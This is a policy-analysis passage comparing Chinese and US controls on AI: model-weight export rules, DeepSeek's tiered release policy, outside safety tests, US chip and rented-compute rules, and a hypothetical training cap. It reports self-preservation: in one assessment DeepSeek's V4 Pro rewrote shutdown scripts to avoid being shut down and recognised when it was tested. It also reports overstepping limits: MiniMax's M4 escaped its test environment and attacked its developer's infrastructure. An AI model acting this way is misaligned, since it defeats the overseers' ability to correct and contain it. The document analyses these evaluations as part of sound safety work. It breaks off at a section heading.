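The United States had already tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

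| | US rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 FLOP |
| Other tests for a model | None for size or ranking | Parameters, ranking, sensitive training data |
| Open weights | Exempt | Automatic licence on publication, then outside the controls |
| Destination | Stricter for some countries than others | No list of countries, but extra help for members of a China-backed AI organisation |
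| Models trained elsewhere | Covered if developers used US-controlled chips | Covers transfers from China |
| Status | Abandoned in May 2025 | Draft, with export registration in force |

American officials exempted open models because they judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The Chinese ministries reached much the same conclusion, but their draft leaves the government more control. Under the American rule, a company could publish a very large open model without telling the Commerce Department, whereas a Chinese company must first seek MOFCOM's approval, even if the ministry currently always grants it.

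According to Yuyuan Tantian, the Americans discriminate between countries while China applies objective technical criteria to everyone. This is partly right, because the draft names no countries and the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any. But it also includes a promise of more convenience and support for exports needed for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. Licensing also lets officials consider the destination case by case, so a laboratory applying to install its model in Washington is unlikely to get the same treatment as one applying for Islamabad.

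The American rule also reached further abroad, since it could apply to weights that a foreign company had produced outside the United States with chips subject to US controls. The Chinese draft applies to technology leaving China, although its entry on changes of ownership is meant to cover companies that try to move abroad with that technology.

The shared figure of 10^26 could be useful if the two governments ever negotiated a common definition of a very large model, but it probably doesn't mean that they agree about what happens above it. The number had been familiar since Biden's 2023 executive order, and Chinese officials looking for a threshold would have found it in almost any foreign text on the subject.

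### Security, leverage and safety

The official explanation combines national security with AI safety. The spokesperson said the controls would guard against technology getting out of control or spreading improperly, and would keep AI under human control at all times. One example given was tools for generating malicious code, which "non-state actors" might use against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems. The call for dialogue with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control also went further than a notice about trade licences required.

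Safety explains the two cyber entries well. It also fits the exclusion of APIs, because a company that keeps the weights can watch for abuse and cut off a dangerous user. But it doesn't explain the treatment of open weights well, since non-state actors who can't buy a licensed copy from a Chinese laboratory can download a free one. No published test covers whether a model resists shutdown or can help make a pathogen. If officials had designed the rules mainly to prevent a catastrophe, they would probably have looked at a model's dangerous abilities before letting anyone publish it.

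Ordinary national security explains more of the list. A state would want to keep the models trained on core data, the agents for defence and government, and the chip designs from foreign intelligence services or competitors. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on importing technology and now exports it as well, so it has to prevent the outflow of core technologies. The 12 solar entries support this reading, since they don't address fears of losing control of AI. The spokesperson defended them by saying that solar technology has uses in space and defence, but China also has a large commercial lead in solar manufacturing to protect.

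Rivalry with Washington is a third motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as the latest step to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to security and to its competition with the United States. In Chinese commentary, Nanfengchuang writes that the list gives China bargaining chips and a bottom line in international negotiations on AI, and Yuyuan Tantian expects it to give the country more say over global rules.

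In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes the best case that Beijing wants the controls for leverage. Companies and researchers around the world have come to depend on cheap, open Chinese models. She argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. This would explain why the ministries created a licence for open weights and then made it automatic. They lose almost nothing now, and they could end automatic approval later without building a new system.

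The threat is limited because Beijing can't take back K3 or V4-Pro. Foreign users could keep using the models they have already downloaded, and would feel the loss gradually as those models fell behind. Chinese laboratories would also lose out, because many of them win users and attention abroad through open releases. The threat is most credible for a future model clearly better than any open model from elsewhere, which China would first have to produce.

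Security and leverage seem to explain the draft better than safety does, though the cyber entries show that safety played some part. Both of the stronger motives give Beijing reasons to want its laboratories to train more powerful models. An export control gives more leverage when other countries want the product, and a government protecting a lead does not want to shrink it. The draft is therefore good evidence that Beijing will restrict where frontier models go, but weak evidence that it would accept a limit on how they are trained.

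The export rules might still be useful for such a limit, because Chinese companies now have an official figure to measure their training runs against and a ministry that expects them to do so. To turn this into a notice system for domestic training, the government would need to require companies to submit their figures before training, not only before export, specify which stages of training count, and give an agency the right to check the logs. In October, according to Yuyuan Tantian, companies wanted to know whether clearer operating instructions for the export rules would follow.

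## DeepSeek's and MiniMax's own release rules

Under the October export draft, a Chinese company could publish a very capable model without anyone testing how dangerous it is. Some developers have begun running such tests and holding back part of what they build. DeepSeek has the most detailed rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from frontier models. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026) describes the policy as an internal framework, so DeepSeek can change it and no regulator enforces it.

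### How DeepSeek decides what to release

The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, and loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves. The state's registration tests have no separate category for most of these risks.

程 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) that, for each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a particular release channel make the remaining risk acceptable. For example, a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that deceives them unprompted.

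DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own website and API, but those filters run on its servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. DeepSeek therefore approves the hosted service and the open weights separately, and tests every candidate for open release with the filters off, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). These tests can still understate the risk, because someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. A model that declines to write malware in DeepSeek's test might write it after such training.

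DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels for each risk separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still reach the top level for cyberattacks.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
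| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below frontier models | Red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above frontier models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; committee approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. The company measures this distance by expert judgement and sets no fixed numbers, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models, so outsiders might learn that a model passed but not how close it came to failing.

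The assessors record each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, how much the new model adds to the risk, and how the risk accumulates. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

A new ethics committee oversees DeepSeek's policy and can block the open release of any model at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026)). DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them, which should help. But the committee includes managers and product staff, who will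 feel commercial pressure to release models. It would be more convincing if some of its permanent members came from outside the company.

The levels apply to models being considered for release, so under these rules DeepSeek could train an L3 model and use it in-house without the committee's approval. However, the policy promises to protect weights against theft.

Future model cards, the documents that accompany each release, must state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish. These statements will be the easiest part of the policy for outsiders to check.

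### A scale that moves with competitors

DeepSeek's levels compare a model with what other companies have released, so a model's level can change even if the model itself doesn't. Suppose testers score models on cyberattack capability from 0 to 100. The strongest open model scores 60, the frontier models score 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 65. The new model is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Alibaba then publishes an open model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval. A fixed compute threshold avoids this, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP stays above a threshold of 10^26 whatever Alibaba releases.

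A reasonable argument supports the relative scale. Attackers who can already download the model that scores 70 gain little from one that scores 65, so DeepSeek would lose users by holding the weaker model back, and no one would be much safer. The scale also adjusts as the technology advances.

However, the scale makes DeepSeek's standard depend on its least careful competitor. If every Chinese laboratory adopted the same rule, one reckless release would weaken the standard for all of them. Two careful laboratories could also take turns publishing models, each slightly stronger than the other's last one. The red-line analysis at L2 and the record of accumulated risk should catch some of these releases. But a model at L1 doesn't need a red-line analysis, so a laboratory could publish a dangerous model because a competitor had already published a more dangerous one.

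The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves, because DeepSeek sets it by comparison with leading closed models available through an API, many of which are American. DeepSeek's models could become more capable before reaching L3 if American companies released stronger ones, but would reach it sooner if those companies slowed down or kept their best models in-house. American restraint would therefore tighten DeepSeek's rule on open weights, though DeepSeek could still train the same model and sell access to it. The ranking test in the October export draft has a similar weakness.

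### Restrictions at MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot

While DeepSeek wrote a general policy, MiniMax had to decide what to do with a particular model. Its new flagship, M4, has 2.7 trillion parameters, which is enough to meet the parameter test in the export draft. What the model did before launch is more alarming than its size. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, describes what MiniMax found during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error:

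- M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and patched numerous severe, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.
- It combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment, gain greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

MiniMax strengthened its internal defences in response. It also restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited group of compliant research institutions in China. MiniMax is in effect running a small licensing system and deciding who may use the most dangerous abilities. The group excludes foreign researchers who defend software, even though the flaws M4 finds are probably in programs they use too.

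The restrictions came too late to prevent the attack on MiniMax's own systems, which happened before the public had access to the model. China's registration and export rules would not have prevented it either. M4 is probably the best Chinese example so far of why a government might want to regulate development as well as release.

The method MiniMax used to restrict the public version also matters. If it trained the model to refuse certain requests, users who obtained the weights could probably train those refusals away, but rebuilding an ability that MiniMax had removed would be harder.

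Two other Chinese companies took narrower steps in the autumn. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In a staged release, a company widens access gradually and looks for abuse before each expansion. This suits open models well if the company publishes the weights last, because it can't take them back. In October the newsletter reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Such restrictions can work on a hosted service, but they don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

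### From general promises to red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the think tank CAICT. The commitments included testing models for serious risks, setting up safety teams and being open about what the models could and could not do. Chinese models were approaching the frontier at about that time. DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

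A year later, they had still produced few public results. When DeepSeek released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety before launch. But DeepSeek had reportedly already completed an evaluation of frontier risks and had not disclosed the results, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

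The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

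These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. An average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions, and a small update to an old model may not need its own public assessment. Some of the models also predate the 2024 commitments. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful. The companies may also have run tests in private, as DeepSeek reportedly did, but unpublished results don't help a hospital or a foreign regulator decide whether a model is safe to use.

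The commitments also left open what a company should do when a test goes badly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to answer this in 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and, as early warnings, yellow lines for situations that could lead to them. To judge how close a model is to a line, assessors consider where people will use it, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

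DeepSeek's policy cites the red-line categories in version 2.0 of this framework. DeepSeek uses relative levels to decide how closely to examine a model, and the red lines to decide whether an L3 model is too dangerous to publish. A red line for help with a biological weapon should not move when a competitor releases a stronger model, so the policy would be safer if DeepSeek also required a red-line analysis at L1.

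### Outside tests of Chinese models

About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the most detailed outside test of a current DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the two organizations agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

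In the best-known result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases when it had no guardrails, and in 12% when it had them. A company that ran the downloaded weights without adding its own safeguards would be closer to the condition without guardrails.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the model would do in real work. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, particularly on the standard benchmark for resisting shutdown. A model that knows it is in a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. The assessment also found that the model had limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods, so even when it resisted shutdown, it had limited ability to escape control.

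Results in the other areas were mixed. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help someone with bad intentions troubleshoot laboratory work. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

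V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open model in all five areas that Concordia AI tested. That would probably place V4 Pro at L1 for every risk on DeepSeek's scale, so DeepSeek could publish it without the committee's approval despite the shutdown result. DeepSeek tests a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but a bad tendency alone may not raise the model's level.

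Concordia AI also tracks frontier models from China and elsewhere on a monitoring platform. In an early round, it tried 31 jailbreak methods and found only 40% of the models scored above 80 for resistance. Only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently, which means no Chinese family did. On an honesty test, four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

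According to Concordia AI, safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. M4, which could attack real infrastructure, appeared less than four months after the version of V4 Pro that Concordia AI tested. A reassuring result for one Chinese model can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if they are released only months apart.

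Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek cites, tested DeepSeek's model for a fee and runs the monitoring platform. It did publish an embarrassing result about a paying client, which is a good sign, but a second evaluator with access to unreleased models would make the findings easier to trust.

### Company rules and official pressure

For now, these rules partly fill a gap in state regulation. DeepSeek's policy is stricter than the government's October draft on publishing top-ten models. The draft would automatically give the developer a licence to publish such a model, whereas DeepSeek might refuse to publish it at L3.

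The policy may also be a response to official pressure. It came within three months of the CAC's warning about loss of control, version 3.0 of the safety framework and the export draft. The ethics committee looks like a direct response to state rules, because China's general rules on science ethics review also call for a committee of at least seven members with a chair, and the 2026 trial measures apply ethics review to AI. But DeepSeek designed the levels itself, and no published Chinese rule required them.

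Official pressure had earlier discouraged companies from discussing AI risks, and Chang and Hsiao linked their silence to Beijing's caution in a 2025 article. DeepSeek now publishes its risk policy and lets an outside group report that its model resists shutdown. Global Times, a state newspaper, presents such measures as signs that a company is responsible. Officials seem to have become more comfortable with public discussion of these risks, though this doesn't show that they asked for it.

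Some of the pressure probably came from the EU. Its AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and its code of practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek does. V4-Pro is close to the EU's compute threshold, and a company expecting questions from the European Commission would find a written risk policy and an outside assessment useful.

DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to act before the government does. Meinhardt and Nong wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support has played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but is not guaranteed to continue. DeepSeek's new policy restates its commitment to open weights. If the company can show that it holds back its most dangerous models, officials have less reason to restrict all its models.

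The policy will be hardest to follow when it conflicts most with business interests, and 刘 questions whether companies will keep to their own safety rules in such cases. For instance, DeepSeek might have an L3 model ready to publish just as a competitor is about to release a similar one. To follow the policy, the committee would have to give up users and attention for a safety margin that outsiders can't see.

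The state will most likely adopt parts of these rules eventually. Companies already help TC260 write its standards, and MOFCOM could make the automatic licence depend on a test without filters and a signed statement of the results. That would turn a voluntary check on open release into a legal requirement with little new bureaucracy. It would be harder to base a limit on training on company practice, because all four companies' restrictions concern who may use a finished model.

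## US chip controls and China's shortage of compute

No Chinese rule limits how much compute a laboratory may use for training, but American export controls limit how much it can get. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time its default was to refuse them. The controls limit training compute only loosely, because having fewer chips slows a training run but does not cap its total compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes about three months on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 15 months on 5,000. A Chinese laboratory with 5,000 chips could still complete the run, but by then its competitors would probably have released several newer models.

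### Four years of changing rules

The first controls set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department adjusted the limits and required exporters to give notice before shipping some chips just below them. It also began to require licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Later it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, setting a limit that every type then in production exceeded (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Chinese chip makers need this memory too, so the restriction also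 affects Huawei.

President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched from presuming refusal to judging each application, and capped sales to China at half the volume shipped to US customers (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

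According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington also raised tariffs on the same class of chips.

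In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. A year later Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for the Sinica Podcast, described Beijing's continuing "hard line" on Nvidia imports. She thinks Beijing cares more about the long-term development of AI than about racing to build the most advanced model.

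If she is right, this is probably the closest Beijing has come to limiting its own laboratories' compute. But Beijing was probably trying to protect demand for Chinese chips, and laboratories kept using Nvidia hardware in other countries. The episode suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress to gain independence, but it isn't evidence about whether Beijing would do so for safety.

### Training on rented chips abroad

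A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) explains. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia could buy the chips and keep them in its building, while a Beijing laboratory sends over its code and data, runs the training remotely and downloads the finished weights. The chips never enter China or belong to a Chinese company. In July 2026 Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on such offshore partners, using hardware in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

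Washington's own delay helped Chinese AI companies get access to restricted chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would drop the Biden framework, which would have required licences for advanced chips in much of the world, but it took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

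In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023. The requirement depended on who received the chips, so it did not cover a laboratory that only rented them from a foreign operator.

The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 deals with renting directly. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). To get this figure for a chip, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

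989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. At half of peak speed, a cluster that size would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, roughly a third of the estimated pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese laboratory that stayed below the threshold could run experiments and train small models, but could not realistically train a frontier model.

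BIS counts linked data centres together, so a laboratory can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run between connected sites. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt under what Morrison Foerster calls the "commercial recommender exception". Alibaba and ByteDance recommend products and videos but also train large models, so officials would have to check what the exempt chips are used for.

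The rule came out as Trump was travelling to Asia to meet Xi, and days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal involving an employee of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. It says it complies with US export controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department had to issue it. Trump said his administration was split between one official who wanted to be friendly with China and another who wanted "a blowup".

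BIS also deleted the Biden framework's control on model weights, formally ending the US 10^26 threshold for exporting models a month after China had proposed one.

The new rule seems to have had some effect already. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the launch could now slip into 2027. The chip rule is only part of the reason, because American companies have also become better at stopping others from distilling their models. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but changes in the rental market are consistent with them. The hourly price of an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip, fell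 from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Offshore training would complicate any Chinese limit. A threshold that applied to data centres in China would not cover a training run in Malaysia, while one that applied to companies headquartered in China would, but officials would have to trust the company's figures or get records from a foreign data-centre operator. If the American rule drives training back to China, it will be easier for Chinese regulators to monitor and harder for American ones.

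### Measuring the gap

Estimates of China's compute shortage measure different things, and the simplest compare spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Per year, the four American companies together planned to spend about 37 times as much as Alibaba, or about nine times as much per company on average. These sums pay for much more than training, including the chips used to answer users' questions.

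The main obstacle to a single large run is access to chips rather than money. A B300 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed and November's price, renting enough of them for 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $180 million. Alibaba could easily afford this if a supplier were allowed to rent it the chips.

A second kind of estimate counts hardware by location. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Location is a fair guide to which government can regulate a cluster, but it doesn't show who uses it, since a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Beijing laboratory rents it.

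Comparing single sites is more useful for estimating the largest possible training run. If the largest Chinese site had a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest American one, a run that took the whole American site one month would take the whole Chinese site ten months. China's total compute could still be more or less than a tenth of America's, since each country has many other sites.

People who work with Huawei's chips told Graylin that the chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and one said "less than H100". Huawei tries to compensate by linking many chips together, with up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which works as a single computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but viable way to train models, though much less effective at reducing the cost of running them. Engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to the chips.

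DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic. In remarks to the company's investors that leaked in July 2026, he said China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). 程 reports that he also saw a historic opportunity to replace foreign chips and thought Huawei could make Nvidia unnecessary within a year. Liang had reason to sound optimistic to investors, and his prediction about Huawei is hard to reconcile with a gap of two generations.

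Liang's estimate of the lag is more believable. It measures progress in time, and it suggests that Chinese laboratories have achieved a lot with a small share of the world's compute by training efficiently, using distillation and renting chips. The American government and American companies are now restricting the last two.

### An equal cap with unequal effects

Suppose American developers can train a model with up to 10^27 FLOP and Chinese developers with up to 5 × 10^25. These figures are illustrative, but the Chinese one is higher than the estimate for V4-Pro. Suppose also that the two governments agree to ban training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

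| | Largest US run | Largest Chinese run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | 20 to 1 |
| Cap of 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 to 1 |
| Same cap, after both countries double their capacity | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 to 1 |
| No cap, after both countries double their capacity | 2 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 20 to 1 |

At first the cap would bind only American developers, who would have to cut their largest runs by 90%, while Chinese developers could double theirs. The chip controls widen this difference, because the less compute Chinese laboratories can get, the less they give up by promising not to use more. If the November rule works as intended, Beijing could sign such an agreement without changing any Chinese laboratory's plans for a year or two.

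Such a cap seems to favor China, which gives Washington an obvious reason to refuse it. The chip controls already limit Chinese training while leaving American companies free, so an American president would need another reason to accept a cap, such as fear of what a 10^27 model might do. A lower cap of 10^25 would bind both sides, but developers have already trained models with more compute than that. A deal in which each country halved its largest run would preserve the 20-to-1 ratio between them, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept it.

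Beijing might still refuse the cap of 10^26. Its first worry would probably be that the cap would equalise new training runs but preserve most of the American lead. Unless the agreement covered existing models, American companies could keep any they had already trained at 10^27. They could use these models for research or distil them into smaller ones within the limit, while no Chinese company could legally train a model to match them. American companies would also keep their chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could start a run of 10^27 the next day, while Chinese companies would still be short of compute.

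An agreement would also require inspectors to check that large Chinese data centres were not running secret training jobs. The inspectors might learn how many chips China has, how well Huawei's chips work, and whether any of the chips are smuggled Nvidia ones. American officials would want this information to design the next export control. The United States has secrets in its data centres too, but it does not depend on a rival for its chips.

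Training also becomes more efficient, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same ability, a run of 10^26 in two years would produce a model as capable as a run of 9 × 10^26 would today, nearly the uncapped American level. Beijing would have accepted inspectors in exchange for a cap that no longer constrained developers much. Chinese laboratories might like this outcome because they are good at saving compute, but finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, and American companies could run more of them.

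None of these objections is decisive. If China expects to fall further behind, it might prefer a two-to-one compute disadvantage with inspectors to a 20-to-one disadvantage without them. But it has much less reason to sign an agreement if it expects Huawei to catch up in a few years, and official Chinese policy is closer to that view.

### Whether scarcity makes restraint likelier

Supporters of the chip controls can argue that the controls make Chinese restraint more likely, because China might accept limits in exchange for relief. The Chinese contacts whom Graylin met in Shanghai most often asked for companies to be removed from US sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, because they thought China was about five years from having its own usable machines for making them.

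So far Washington has not used this bargaining power to get limits on training. The conditions for selling the H200 covered the supply, screening and testing of the chips, but not the size of training runs or the safety of models. Beijing also made the offer less valuable by discouraging purchases. The two leaders left the chip dispute unresolved at the November summit. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI and export controls.

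The other argument for the controls is that they give the United States more time. *2028*, an essay from Anthropic, describes a possible future in which policymakers leave the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones, and it concludes that democracies must lead. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the delays at Moonshot and Zhipu support the claim that closing loopholes slows Chinese developers. The delays also count against Graylin's judgement in July that adaptation had reduced the benefit of further tightening. He cites congressional projections that China will make its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028, which would give Washington about two more years.

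Extra time makes restraint more likely only if someone uses it. American companies could use their lead to develop AI more slowly and carefully, but their $650 billion in planned spending suggests they will not. From Beijing's perspective, there is little reason to hold back while the United States speeds up and blocks China's supply of chips.

The best-supported argument that the controls make restraint less likely is that they feed Chinese distrust of the United States. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that Washington is stretching the meaning of national security and used the scandal around Huang as a pretext. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the record gives these experts some support.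 Within a year the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China and, three days before a summit, threatened to cut off rented compute. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether relief from the controls, promised in exchange for a training limit, would survive the next scandal in Washington.

Chinese developers also told Graylin that scarce compute weakens safety, because a laboratory short of chips is likely to cut corners on testing. As a claim about ordinary tests this is weak. Suppose DeepSeek tested V4-Pro in 100,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the tests would take:

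2 × (49 × 10^9) × (100,000 × 10,000) ≈ 10^20 FLOP

That is about a hundred-thousandth of the model's estimated pre-training compute. Tests using a hundred times as much compute would take only about 0.1%. A shortage of chips also doesn't explain why companies withhold finished results, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025.

The claim that the chip shortage holds back safety research is more convincing for research that involves training. To learn whether attackers could remove a safeguard from open weights, a laboratory has to retrain the model, and it may have to do so many times, on chips that its product teams also want. Engineers who spend months adapting code to Huawei's hardware also have less time for other work. Safety research competes with product work for chips and staff in American laboratories too, but they have far more of both. Extra compute might therefore allow a Chinese laboratory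 to do some more safety work, but unless the compute came with a condition, the laboratory would probably use most of it to train a larger model.

The controls have clearly slowed Chinese training, but there is little evidence that they make Beijing more willing to limit it. They will also become less useful in a negotiation as Huawei improves. If the projection for 2028 is about right, an American offer of chips in exchange for limits on training would be worth much more to Beijing in 2027 than in 2029.

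## Rivalry and the calls to slow down in 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing limits how large a model its companies may train. A common explanation is that each government expects to fall behind if it restricts training and the other doesn't, so neither does, even if both would prefer to slow down. This explanation faced a partial test in 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that development should slow.

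### The race as a game

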